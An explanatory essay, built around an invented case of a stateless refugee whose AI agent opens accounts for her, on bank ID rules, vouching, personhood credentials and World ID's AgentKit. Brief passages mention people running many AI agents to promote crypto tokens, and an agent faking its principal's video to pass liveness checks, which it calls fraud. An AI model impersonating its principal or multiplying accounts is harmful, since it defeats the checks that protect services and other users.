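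"Stateless" will therefore be a proper answer to the question about nationality. Banks' online forms will need to offer it, and if a form doesn't, the agent should stop and contact the bank instead of choosing the country where she was born. Dates of birth can cause similar trouble, because many refugees know only the year and officials often write January 1 on their papers. The agent should use the date on her card, since a different date would be no more accurate and would look like a discrepancy.

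Verification under the new regulation is less flexible than in the United States. The customer will have to present "an identity document, passport or equivalent" or use an electronic ID that meets EU standards. References and database checks alone are not a general alternative. For the woman, much depends on what counts as equivalent to a passport, which the regulation leaves largely to technical standards from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. Where the risk is lower, a bank can delay verification for up to 60 days after the relationship begins. That would let her start receiving wages while she looks for better evidence, but she would still need to provide it.

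A US bank would have trouble recording her, because it needs a government number even if it is satisfied of her identity. An EU bank could record her as stateless from 2027 but might not accept her card as proof of identity.

### Why banks refuse people the rules would let in

Banks often turn away people they could legally serve. In a practice called de-risking, they refuse, restrict or end services for customers, often a whole group at once, instead of assessing and managing the risk those customers pose. FATF said in 2014 that cutting off entire classes of customers without seriously considering their individual risk is not in line with its standards. The practice continued, mostly for commercial reasons.

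A hypothetical calculation shows how little a bank would earn from the woman's account. If her 180 dollars arrives at the start of each month and she spends it evenly, her average balance is 90 dollars. A bank that earns 3% a year on that balance makes 2.70 dollars a year. If an employee paid 20 dollars an hour spends half an hour on her unfamiliar document, the check costs 10 dollars, or nearly four years of that income. Card fees would add a little income, but a single follow-up call would cancel it out. A customer with a passport can go through an automated check in seconds.

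Penalties give banks another reason to refuse customers without papers. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about 3 billion dollars to US authorities over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Those failures were mainly in monitoring transactions, not in accepting customers who lacked papers, but the size of the penalty makes compliance staff cautious about anything unusual. A bank that wrongly rejects a refugee will rarely pay anything comparable. Even if she has a legal right to an account, she probably can't afford to enforce it.

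When FATF published its 2025 guidance, its then president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, argued that most financially excluded people are not higher risk and lack services because of cost or missing documents. She was supporting FATF's own reform, not reporting measured crime rates. Her argument does fit the economics, since a bank can lose money on an honest customer with an unusual document.

Banks also say, with some justification, that they can't be sure what "lower risk" means. CGAP, a financial inclusion research group housed at the World Bank, raised this problem in *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* while FATF was still consulting on its guidance. CGAP observed that countries and institutions had been reluctant to identify lower risks, and that FATF's own messages were often unclear. For instance, FATF holds that small transactions can finance terrorism, which leaves banks unsure whether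 a small terrorist payment carries a lower risk than a large one or whether they should always assume the worst consequences. A compliance officer who assumes the worst will never classify any customer as lower risk, however little the customer earns.

CGAP also objected that the draft used the term "financial exclusion risk" without explaining whether individual banks or only governments had to assess that risk. FATF wants more people to have accounts, yet its standards sometimes require a bank to exclude someone, for example when due diligence fails, and the draft did not explain how to reconcile the two. It also gave little guidance on fixed requirements such as Recommendation 16, where assessing a customer's risk does not help if she lacks a detail that must accompany the payment. The draft gave supervisors a new duty to review banks' measures but no clear instructions for what to do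 if they found those measures too strict.

FATF addressed some of this in the final version, according to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*. The guidance now states that exclusion can itself undermine the standards by driving money into unregulated channels, a position FATF had taken in 2011 but had not held consistently. It has more detail on the role of supervisors and many more examples. It also advises that when two measures would both deal with a risk effectively, the less burdensome is usually better. A bank could use this to justify calling a refugee agency where it would previously have insisted on a passport. But this is only advice, and someone at the bank must still judge that the call would be effective.

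FATF also broadened its definition of inclusion to cover the use of suitable services as well as access to them. CGAP suggests that policymakers may have to reconsider accounts that people can open but hardly use because the limits are so tight.

The results on Recommendation 16 were more mixed. CGAP credits FATF with providing for senders and recipients who lack a government identity or a formal address, but expects that verifying them may still be difficult. The lighter requirements for payments below 1,000 dollars or euros don't help much in practice, because large banks don't apply them to cross-border payments. If the woman's agent sends 40 dollars to her cousin abroad, the bank may well ask for the same details as for a payment of 4,000 dollars.

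FATF also kept an exemption for card payments for goods and services but declined to extend it to instant bank transfers, because delegations worried that these are fast and hard to reverse. This could matter for agents, which might otherwise use an instant transfer instead of a card that their principal cannot get. CGAP expects FATF to return to the question as instant payments spread.

If a bank rejects the woman, her agent should first find out whether the reason was the law or the bank's own policy. In the EU it can ask for the written explanation and check whether she qualifies for a basic account. In the United States it can ask what procedures the bank has for customers without a photo ID. If the reason was the bank's policy, another bank may accept her. If the law requires a number or document that she doesn't have, every bank in the country should refuse her for the same reason,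 and applying to more of them would only give her personal details to more banks.

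## Establishing who someone is without state documents

If a bank rejects the woman's registration card because of its own policy rather than the law, her agent can offer other evidence from institutions that already have a file on her and from people who know her. The bank must be able to check this evidence with someone other than her, because an agent can send a forged letter as easily as a real one.

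### Records held by refugee agencies and migration authorities

The reliability of a refugee agency's card depends on the register behind it. When UNHCR registers someone, its staff interview her, photograph her and, in many countries, scan her fingerprints or irises. Her name and date of birth often rest on her own account and whatever papers she has. The scans make it hard for her to enrol again under another name. The register is therefore better evidence that she is the person who enrolled than that the name on the card is her birth name.

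A bank can check a card remotely only if the agency offers a way to do so. In Malaysia, UNHCR has an app that reads a code on its cards and shows whether they are genuine. Elsewhere, the bank may have to write to the agency, which will want the woman's consent before it answers. Checking with the agency exposes a forged card, but not a registration bought from a corrupt official, because the registration is in the agency's records. It also doesn't expose a borrowed card unless somebody compares the holder's face or fingerprints with the record.

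Most people without ID, including the villager whose birth nobody registered, cannot get one of these cards because they are not refugees.

The Dzaleka refugee camp in Malawi shows that a bank can serve registered refugees in large numbers. UNHCR's *Banking services in Dzaleka Refugee Camp* (2019) reports that New Finance Bank opened a branch there in April 2018, the first by any financial institution since the camp began in 1994. By March 2019, refugees had 5,214 savings accounts. They had opened about 1,000 of these at a city branch before the camp had its own. The bank therefore already accepted refugees, and distance was probably a major reason the others hadn't opened accounts.

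*World's first bank in refugee camp brings hope to residents* (African Business, 2020) reports that the number of accounts passed 7,500 by November 2019 and that the bank hired refugees to promote its services to their neighbours. In December 2024 the branch had 14,800 active refugee accounts. Crown Agents Bank gives a higher, undated figure of 17,420, but this includes Malawian customers from the surrounding area and may include unused accounts.

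These accounts are small. In March 2019 deposits totaled 147,120 dollars, or about 28 dollars per account, even less than the woman in the invented case would keep in hers. The bank had also made 100 loans totaling about 43,000 dollars and reported that borrowers had made every repayment so far. That is encouraging, but the branch was less than a year old, and loan repayments don't show how many customers gave a false name.

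The bank at Dzaleka had advantages that a bank elsewhere may lack. The government and UNHCR run the camp together, and the ministry responsible for refugees was a partner in the project, so the bank did not have to decide by itself whether to trust an unfamiliar card. It could also serve thousands of people with the same kind of document in one place, which spread the cost of training staff to recognise it.

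A migration authority can provide stronger evidence, because it is part of the state and may have examined a person's passport or interviewed her at length. Sweden gives asylum seekers a card showing that they have applied for asylum, but the card is not an identity document. Swedish banks therefore check with the migration agency online, so a forged card is of little use. Someone could still apply for asylum under a false name or try to use another applicant's file, so the bank should also compare the customer's face with a photograph.

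FATF presents the Swedish process as good practice, but its announcement gives no figures on how many accounts banks have opened this way or how often the agency cannot confirm an identity. The process does not help people without a file, including migrants who have never applied for anything and most people who are stateless in the country where they were born.

### Consular cards, letters and past dealings

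A consular card shows that a foreign government regards the holder as its citizen under a particular name. How much this proves depends on the consulate's checks. In 2003 an FBI official told Congress that Mexico's consular card was unreliable, partly because Mexico had no central database to stop people from getting more than one. Mexico has since improved the card's security. A person may still use someone else's birth certificate to get a genuine card, and a bank often has no quick way to check the card with the consulate. Stateless people cannot get a consular card, and it is often unsafe for refugees to apply for one.

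Letters from support organisations are easier to get. A shelter can confirm that a woman has slept there since March and that its staff know her by a particular name. But the letter itself proves almost nothing, since anyone with a computer can copy a letterhead. The bank should contact the organisation using details from a public register or the organisation's own website, because the number printed on the letter may be the forger's. Even a genuine letter may repeat only what the woman told the staff. People who avoid support organisations or live far from one will have no letter.

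Fiji's financial intelligence unit lets banks accept a letter from a "suitable referee" for a customer who lacks the usual papers. The referee can be a village headman, a religious leader, an employer or, for cane field workers, an official of the Fiji Sugar Corporation. The letter gives the referee's contact details, states how long the referee has known the customer, and confirms the customer's name, address and occupation. The referee and the customer both sign it.

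These letters should work well in a village, where the headman knows everyone and the bank knows how to reach him. They would probably work less well in a large city, where a bank clerk doesn't know whether the signer is really a pastor. It is unclear how many Fijian accounts depend on these letters, or how many of the letters have turned out to be false.

Records of past dealings, such as a year of wage payments, rent receipts or mobile-money transfers, suggest that someone has used the same name in ordinary life for some time. *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, the UK government guide also known as *Good Practice Guide 45* (GPG 45), calls this kind of evidence "activity history". It says that an organisation can become more confident in a person's identity as it collects more evidence, and can reuse other organisations' checks. A bank could therefore start with weak evidence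 and improve on it.

The best way to check a payment record is to get it directly from the company that holds it. An agent can log in and download a statement, but a fraudster can edit the file, and criminals sell old accounts with a convincing history. Records also tend to favour people who already use formal services. The woman would have no payment history if her employer paid her in cash. If he paid her through the shared phone, the records might be in her brother's name.

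### Vouching in the United Kingdom

Vouching means a known person confirms who someone is. It helps people who don't appear on any useful register, but an organisation needs rules to stop applicants from finding a friend who will lie for them. The UK's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) has published detailed rules in *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026). The rules take effect at the same time as version 1.0 of the government's framework for digital verification services and replace looser guidance on accepting vouches.

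Under these rules, a verification service does the following:

1. It checks that the voucher is eligible. He must already know the applicant and must hold, or have retired from, a listed position of authority, such as doctor, accountant, civil servant or airline pilot. He can't be her relative or partner or live at her address.
2. It verifies the voucher's own identity to at least a medium level of confidence under GPG 45.
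3. It tells the voucher what can happen if he knowingly vouches for a false identity, and confirms that the applicant understands that the vouch is taking place.
4. It photographs the applicant during the process. She cannot upload an old picture. If the vouch takes place in person, by phone or by video, both people must be present.
5. The voucher signs and dates a declaration that the details are accurate to the best of his knowledge.
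6. The service stores a record. This includes both names, the voucher's position and how long he has known her, her photograph, her date of birth, any address she has, the date and a reference number.

Other organisations can accept this record for six months if they can confirm that it is genuine, for example by checking a digital signature. Only an individual can vouch, because a charity or a school can't recognise a face. But a teacher can vouch for a pupil she knows only through the school. There is no fixed minimum for how long the two must have known each other, although an organisation can set one.

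The rules rely on the voucher having something to lose. A doctor who lies could be convicted of a crime and might also lose her job. This argument is weaker for some positions on the list, such as company director, because it costs little to set up a company. The rules also don't limit how many people one person can vouch for, so a single dishonest accountant could vouch falsely for many people before anyone noticed.

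A service must refuse a vouch from anyone it knows has given a false one in the past five years. It also can't share a record once it learns that either person gave false details. But if one service catches someone giving a false vouch, another that hasn't heard about it could still accept a vouch from that person.

GPG 45 limits how much a vouch can count for. A vouch can score at most 2 out of 4 for its strength as evidence, and only if the service has verified the person vouching to a high level of confidence. If that confidence is only medium, the maximum is 1. A vouch can score no more than 1 for showing that the identity belongs to the applicant, and it can't replace a separate check for signs of identity fraud.

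The record includes the applicant's date of birth and address only so that organisations can later match it to the right person. It is not evidence that either is correct, so a bank that must verify a date of birth will need other evidence, even if a doctor has vouched for the customer.

Some British organisations have looser rules. *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*, a help page for credit union members, describes Vouchsafe as certified under the government's framework. The applicant names a referee, who receives a link by email or text message and must be over 18 and have valid ID. Family members and close friends qualify. This makes finding a referee much easier for someone who knows no accountants, but a relative's vouch would not meet OfDIA's rules, and relatives have less reason to be impartial.

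### Referees and references in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) mainly for federal agencies' online services. The guidelines separate the person who vouches, called an applicant reference, from the person who decides, called a trusted referee.

An applicant reference supports the applicant. He can vouch for her identity when she lacks enough evidence, confirm particular details such as her name, or explain her circumstances, such as homelessness. The identity service must verify his identity to at least the level she is trying to reach. It then records his role and his relationship to her. If a risk assessment calls for proof of that relationship, he may have to show something like a professional certificate. Unlike the UK rules, NIST's do not list acceptable occupations or exclude relatives, though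 a service can set its own requirements.

A trusted referee works on behalf of the service, or of the organisation that relies on it. She makes a judgement where the standard process fails, and the guidelines list people who can't obtain the required evidence among those she may help. The service must train her to recognise forged documents, compare faces and notice signs that someone is coercing the applicant. If no official record exists, she can compare the details on extra documents with the strongest document available. She must record what she saw and decided, and give her reasons if she says no.

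Suppose a man lost his papers in a flood. His former employer, acting as his reference, tells the service that she has known him by the same name for six years. The trusted referee checks this against a payslip and an expired work permit, looks at his face on a video call and decides whether the evidence is consistent. Either person alone would be less convincing, since the employer may be biased and the referee has never met him before.

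The service must clearly explain to the reference the legal consequences he may face for a false statement. NIST doesn't set the penalties, but it requires the service to investigate fraud and inform the organisations that rely on the service. The service must also have controls to detect collusion between its staff and applicants.

NIST only recommends that services offer trusted referees and accept references, so an adult applicant may find neither. The guidelines still require at least one government identifier, even at the lowest of their three levels of assurance, and a reference who vouches for someone's name can't supply a number that no government has issued. The process may therefore help someone who has lost a card a great deal, but someone who has never been registered anywhere may not be able to complete it.

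### India's introducers

India used vouching in Aadhaar, its national identity system. Aadhaar gives each person a 12-digit number linked to their face, fingerprints and irises, and it is open to residents as well as citizens. A minister told Parliament that the committee that designed the enrolment rules had recommended three ways to verify applicants: supporting documents, introducers who vouch for them, and the national population register.

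An introducer is someone whom a registrar, such as a state government or a bank, has authorised to confirm the identity of people without documents. UIDAI's *Understanding Aadhaar Enrolment and Update* (2019) explains that introducers must be registered with both the registrar and UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar. The Free Press Journal's *Indore* lists doctors, teachers, postmen, health workers and charity representatives among those eligible. The registrar can appoint introducers to help people who are homeless or destitute, so applicants don't need to already have a friend in a respected job.

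UIDAI's original regulations required the enrolment centre to record the introducer's name and Aadhaar number. According to a 2020 UIDAI handbook, the introducer also had to sign the form or mark it with a thumbprint. Staff then scanned the applicant's face, fingerprints and irises, and UIDAI searched its database for a match before issuing a number. A false introduction could give someone the wrong name, but the search made it hard for that person to collect several identities, a safeguard that isn't built into a British vouch.

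However, few people used the route. In 2015 the authority disclosed, in reply to an information request, that about 219,000 of the 835 million numbers issued by then, or roughly 0.03%, had gone to people with an introducer. Nearly everyone else had shown existing documents. Most Indians may already have had some kind of document, but registrars may also have appointed too few introducers, or people without documents may never have heard of the option.

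It isn't clear how much of the route survives. UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) Regulations, 2016*, as amended up to November 2025, still define introducers and require registrars to make reasonable efforts to enrol people without documents by the alternative methods in regulation 10. But UIDAI replaced regulation 10 in September 2023, and the new version refers only to documents and electronic records. A UIDAI enrolment form offers a choice between documents and confirmation by the head of the family, but the regulations reserve that confirmation for children and people with a legal guardian. An adult without papers should ask the enrolment centre what it accepts before paying for the journey.

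The regulations also require the authority to deactivate a person's number if it finds that she enrolled without valid supporting documents. The number stays inactive until she provides them, so someone who never had documents could lose her number and have no means of restoring it. Impersonating someone at enrolment is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

### When a registration does harm

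In Kenya, being on a refugee register has stopped some citizens from getting a national ID. During droughts and conflict, poor Kenyans living near the Dadaab camps registered as refugees to get food and medical care. Years later, when they applied for national ID cards, officials found their fingerprints in the refugee database and turned them away. Campaigners estimate that around 40,000 people have been affected. The government has cleared some of them after lengthy vetting, but in the meantime they could not prove their citizenship.

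The fingerprint match was probably correct in most of these cases, but it showed only that the person had once enrolled as a refugee. Officials wrongly treated it as proof that she was foreign. A bank could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone with a refugee agency's card lacked a nationality.

In the Indian state of Assam, officials took fingerprints and iris scans from people who were contesting their exclusion from a draft register of citizens. The authorities then locked the data of about 2.7 million people, which kept them from getting Aadhaar identity numbers, even though Aadhaar is not proof of citizenship and many of them were later included in the final register. In August 2024 the state's chief minister announced that about 935,000 of them would receive their numbers.

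An agent that looks for the fastest way to open an account could easily cause this kind of harm. If a bank accepts refugee cards, an agent might suggest that its principal register as a refugee, even though she could pursue a claim to citizenship. The agent should instead explain the possible consequences of registering and refer her to a legal aid group before she gives anyone her fingerprints.

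### What the agent can do by itself

An agent can do most of the paperwork, but many of these procedures require the person to appear at least once. The table shows how the agent and the person could divide the work.

| Evidence | Work for the agent | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee-agency card | Send the card number and the woman's consent to the bank | The agency confirms the record; the woman shows her face |
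| Migration authority's record | Find the confirmation service and fill in the request | The authority answers; the woman shows her face |
| Consular card | Book an appointment and list the papers required | The holder visits the consulate |
| Support letter | Ask for the letter and forward it | A member of staff writes it and answers the bank's call |
| Vouch | Find an eligible voucher and arrange a time | The voucher proves his identity; the woman has her photograph taken |
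| Past dealings | Request records from the companies that hold them | Usually nobody, if the company sends them directly |

NIST requires identity services to use protections against automated attacks, including bot detection, which may stop even an honest agent from doing its share of the work. Services must also look for virtual cameras and forged images. On a video call, staff must ask for unpredictable actions, such as moving an object in front of the face. An agent that generated a video of its principal would be committing the fraud these checks are meant to catch, even if she had asked it to.

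Under NIST's guidelines, a service can issue a continuation code, which links an unfinished online application to a later visit in person. The agent could fill in the forms at home, if the service allows it, and the woman could take the code on paper to an office where someone checks her face and her documents. The paper code also avoids relying on the shared phone. Her brother may have the phone at work, and a code sent to it would expire within ten minutes.

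In the invented case, the agent should begin with the registration card because someone independent can confirm the record behind it. Before submitting anything, the agent should ask the bank whether it has an arrangement with the refugee agency, and ask the agency whether it answers banks' questions. If both say yes, the woman can sign a consent form that names the bank and the details it may check. She then visits a branch or joins a video call so that the bank can compare her with the photograph in the agency's record.

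If the agency doesn't answer such questions, the agent can look for someone to vouch for her. Her brother is a poor choice and would be ineligible under OfDIA's rules. Her employer is better, because he sees her regularly and can confirm her wages. Under the UK rules he would qualify if he were the director of a limited company, but not merely because he employs her. A doctor or teacher who knows her would also do. The agent should get her permission before contacting any of them, since asking an employer to confirm her identity may reveal that she has no papers.

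The agent should send the bank the card and the wage records together, and explain what each shows. The card supports her name and links it to her face, and the wage records show where her money comes from. If the bank accepts the evidence, she should ask for written confirmation of what it checked, which could save her from starting again at the next bank.

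## Showing that someone is one person, or the same person, without a name

Unlike a bank, many services don't need to know which person they are dealing with. A shop that gives new customers a free month needs only uniqueness, meaning that each human can enrol only once. A landlord handing over a flat needs only continuity, meaning that the person here now has the same key or the same face as last time. Either is possible without the other. A man with ten email addresses can show continuity at each, but the addresses don't show that he is only one customer. An election official who dips voters' fingers in ink stops anyone voting twice that day, but couldn't recognise the voters a year later.

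Uniqueness is much harder to check than whether someone has returned. A service can recognise a returning face by comparing it with one stored picture, but it must compare a face with those of everyone who has ever enrolled to show that it is new.

### One actor posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises a well-known result by the computer scientist Douceur: without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can prevent these attacks only under unrealistic assumptions about people's resources and coordination.

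AI agents make the problem worse because an operator can duplicate an agent's abilities at almost no cost (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). Counting agents is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people are behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each human at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it, so that others can see when several agents have the same principal.

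Websites have usually relied on phone numbers or payment cards to check that a user is one person. People without identity papers often can't get either, while a fraudster can rent virtual phone numbers in bulk.

Charging money has a similar weakness. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines what each additional identity costs an attacker when a system demands some resource for each one. An attacker who can reuse a rack of phones pays a lot for the first fake customer but little more for the next thousand. When something is scarce, such as concert tickets, a rich buyer's agents can pay for all of it.

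### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to show uniqueness without giving a name. A personhood credential is a digital credential certifying that its holder is a real person. Each issuer must give a person at most one, and it must be impossible to link a holder's activity at one service to her activity at another, even if the services and the issuer work together.

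In one design that they sketch, it works as follows:

1. A woman enrols. The issuer checks that she is a person and that it hasn't enrolled her already.
2. She gets a pair of matching keys. The private key stays with her, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
3. A shop asks for proof of personhood. Her device answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The shop doesn't learn which one.
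4. Her device also computes a number that serves as her pseudonym at that shop.

The pseudonym can be written as

n = f(k, s)

where k is her private key, s is the name of the shop, and f is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If she comes back to the same shop, n is the same, so the shop can refuse her a second free month. At a different shop s changes, and the new n has no visible relation to the old one.

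The pseudonym therefore gives the shop continuity as well as uniqueness, at least until she loses her phone. The issuer can then cancel her key only if it kept a record of which one was hers, and that record reduces her privacy. In this design a replacement key would also change n at every shop, so an honest customer would lose her history and a banned customer could return as a new one. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial remedy, since a lost or stolen credential would soon stop working anyway.

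They also want several issuers, even though a single one would enforce the limit more strictly. A single issuer would have a great deal of power, and anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or be shut out. If a shop accepts three issuers, a cheat can get at most three free months. The shop can probably tolerate that, and a customer whom one issuer turns away can try another.

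The paper proposes all of this but reports no trial. Adler worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the largest existing scheme. But the paper says it doesn't endorse any particular system.

### When the issuer asks for a passport

An issuer has three main ways to find out whether it has enrolled someone before: existing identity documents, biometrics, and the person's social connections. Documents are the easiest starting point because states already limit how many each person can hold. Adler and colleagues suggest building the first systems on driving licences and passports.

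But that would exclude the same people again. The woman in the invented case can't enrol without a passport, so she can't prove that she is one person, even to a shop that has no interest in her nationality or name. She might even be worse off, because a shop that used to accept any email address would now turn her away without ever learning that the reason was a missing passport. Having several issuers doesn't help her if they all ask for the same documents. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention refugees in particular.

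Social connections avoid the need for identity papers but are weak evidence of uniqueness. Two groups of friends can each truthfully confirm that a man exists, and he can collect a credential from each. Some systems try to detect fake accounts by mapping who trusts whom, on the assumption that honest users are well connected to one another and have few links to fake accounts. A refugee who arrived last month and knows two people could look much like a fake account on such a map.

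"Pseudonym parties" rely more on physical presence. Everyone who wants a credential gathers at the same time, and each person present gets one. Nobody can be in two places at once, so nobody can collect a second credential. This requires no papers, but everyone has to attend in person.

A refugee agency that already scans irises or fingerprints could in principle issue personhood credentials, since its register's main strength is showing that someone enrolled only once. This would not help people who aren't refugees.

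### World ID and AgentKit

The largest biometric scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, enrols people with the Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and checks it against the codes of people already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a World ID. Unlike document-based issuers, World doesn't require a passport, so it doesn't exclude people who lack one.

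World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* (Miller, 2026) reports almost 18 million users in 160 countries by April 2026. That is still only about one person in 450 worldwide, so a shop that accepted only World ID would turn away nearly everyone.

In March 2026 World launched a test version of AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a person with a World ID delegate it to an AI agent. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes World as aiming to show that a unique human is behind an agent "without needing to know who that human is". To show why this is needed, World pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens.

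Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how the company, which sells web searches to AI software, gives each person a limited number of free searches. A person first registers their agent's crypto wallet in a public directory called AgentBook. According to Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents and also accepts AgentKit, only someone who has been to an Orb can do this. When the agent asks for a search, Exa sends it a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets back an anonymous identifier for the person. The search is free if that person has any free ones left. Otherwise, the agent has to pay. Agents with the same person behind them share one allowance, so running more agents doesn't get that person more free searches.

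This is useful for rationing, but it shows only that somebody with a World ID registered the wallet at some point, not that she asked for this particular search. It also appears less private than the credential Adler and colleagues describe. An agent that uses the same wallet at two services shows both of them the same address, so they could compare their records.

In June 2026, World opened AgentKit to individuals who want to delegate tasks, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. In October it made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes three kinds of proof that the app handles. Proof of Human shows that someone is unique and still requires a visit to an Orb. Proof of Presence needs only a quick check on a phone, but World doesn't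 offer it as evidence of uniqueness. Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age or nationality from government credentials, so people without such credentials can't use it.

World also announced tools for banks in October, including checks on AI agents, but Torpey (2026) notes in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World named no bank as a customer.

### Rented and coerced credentials

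A person can enrol honestly and then sell or rent out the credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services let one credential open many accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. They mainly argue that limiting each person to one credential keeps the supply small and means holders lose more by giving theirs up. They also require issuers to set expiry dates or check repeatedly that the original holder still has the credential.

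These measures make cheating more expensive, but how much a buyer must pay depends on how poor the seller is. For someone who earns 180 dollars a month, 20 dollars is more than three days' income. She may not value a credential she rarely uses, and may not realise that a buyer's misconduct could get her banned from services she needs later.

World can ask for a new selfie and compare it with a signed copy of the Orb's picture stored on the user's phone. This should stop most thieves, but it doesn't stop rentals, because the owner can take a selfie whenever the renter needs one. AgentKit may make renting easier, because registration happens once and the steps that Exa lists for each request don't include a face check. But a fraudster still has to find another person for each additional allowance.

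Coercion is harder to address. An employer or relative could force someone to go to an Orb, or hold her phone up to her face, and the website would receive the same proof as if she had given it freely. Staff at an enrolment point might notice that she is frightened, but software that confirms only that a unique human exists cannot detect this. Being able to cancel the credential privately would help if she could get to another phone.

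### Failed scans and long journeys

Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, which is the main argument for biometrics. But eye disease can spoil an iris scan and manual work can wear down fingerprints, and Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy can differ between demographic groups. The system can also mistake a newcomer for somebody who has already enrolled. If p is the chance that two different people match by accident and N is the number already enrolled, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is about

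1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that the system falsely matches two different people, is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly refuse about 1.8% of newcomers. With a billion enrolled, it would refuse about 63%. This value of p is invented, and a good iris system may do far better, but the example shows why a matching method that works well for unlocking a phone can fail at proving uniqueness. Anyone the system refuses needs a human review or another issuer.

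Distance is a more ordinary problem. The app is easy to download, but the nearest Orb may be in another city. World is offering to put Orbs in the offices of corporate clients, which doesn't help a seamstress in a small town. Torpey reports that the first firms lined up are mostly in finance.

### Who controls enrolment

An issuer can decide who gets a credential and which services may use it. Adler and colleagues also worry that hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents. They recommend audits, published code and competing issuers, but when they wrote, no competitor was close to World's size, and two of those they mention had only thousands of members.

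Uniqueness also makes punishment harder to escape. A service that suspends a credential can keep its holder out for good, which is useful against spammers. But it can also shut out someone whose agent misread a rule and sent forty messages when the limit was ten, because she can't open another account. A service that relies on personhood credentials should therefore offer an appeal that a human decides.

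Regulators have objected both to how World got people's consent and to how much it collected. Torpey lists several of their orders:

- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them crypto tokens.
- The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 on similar grounds.
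- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World in May 2024 to stop scanning, and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- Spain and Portugal blocked it in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended it in May 2025.

The Spanish and Portuguese bans lasted about three months each and have expired. But in December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervises World in the EU, ordered World to provide a data deletion procedure that complies with EU law. World said it would appeal. It is less clear how far the orders in Kenya, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Indonesia still restrict World, so an agent should check with the local authority before sending anyone to an Orb.

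World can answer some of these objections. It keeps the signed image on the user's own phone and has published code for others to inspect. In July 2026 it was also winding down growth based on token rewards, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Ending the rewards would address the main objection in Kenya and the Philippines, but not Hong Kong's objection to collecting the images at all. Keeping the image on the phone is also less reassuring for someone who shares her phone. If the data leaks or someone misuses it, she can't replace her irises.

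### Recognising a returning customer by a key

Showing that someone is the same person as before is much easier than showing that she is only one person. When a customer signs up, her phone creates a pair of keys and gives the service the public one. At her next visit, the service sends a random number, her phone signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, work this way. The service needs no name, Orb or issuer, and the key becomes more valuable as she builds a record of paying on time and treating people well.

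The key is of little use at first contact. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes Friedman and Resnick's argument that if anyone can drop a bad name and start again with a clean one, people have to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones. Their solution is a free pseudonym that nobody can replace, which is roughly what a personhood credential provides. Without such a credential, a newcomer usually has to pay a deposit or accept low limits until she has a record.

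She could bring a record from elsewhere, but a Sybil attacker can fabricate one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback in a public reputation registry for AI agents that runs on several blockchains. On one of them, Base, 770 records included a claimed proof of payment, and the study flagged 713 (92.6%) as Sybil feedback. The rate was almost the same for records with no evidence of any dealings, so a claimed proof of payment did not indicate that a review was genuine.

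Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation formula can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants alike, because an attacker can create fake accounts that copy the whole pattern of ratings among the real ones. Some formulas that start from particular trusted participants can resist these attacks. A landlord should therefore give more weight to one reference from a landlord he knows than to two hundred five-star reviews from strangers.

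On a shared phone, the key will sign for anyone who can unlock it, including the woman's brother. A separate PIN for her agent's app would help, as long as he doesn't know it. A small hardware key that she carries would be better, but a 25-dollar one would cost about a seventh of her monthly wage. If she loses the phone or the hardware key and has no backup, she also loses her history.

The landlord doesn't need any of this to rent her the room. With her permission, he can photograph her when she pays the deposit and compare the photo with her face when she collects the keys. Her brother can't pass that check, even if he has the phone that day.

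### Rules that ask for a legal name

Proving that someone is one person, or the same person as before, doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a verified legal name. A bank has to record and check who its customer is, and a personhood credential is designed to hide that. Adler and colleagues state that their credentials don't validate legal identity, and recommend them as a substitute for ID checks only where legal identity isn't strictly necessary. Even after ten years of perfect continuity, the bank would know only that the same unnamed person kept coming back. World's tools may help a bank detect fake video or automated applications, but the bank still has to carry out customer due diligence.

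The woman's agent therefore shouldn't send her to an Orb in the hope of getting a bank account. None of her three tasks requires proof that she is unique, so she would lose wages to the journey and have her eyes scanned for little benefit. If a service she needs later starts blocking agents that can't prove they act for a human, the agent should first ask whether the service accepts another kind of proof.

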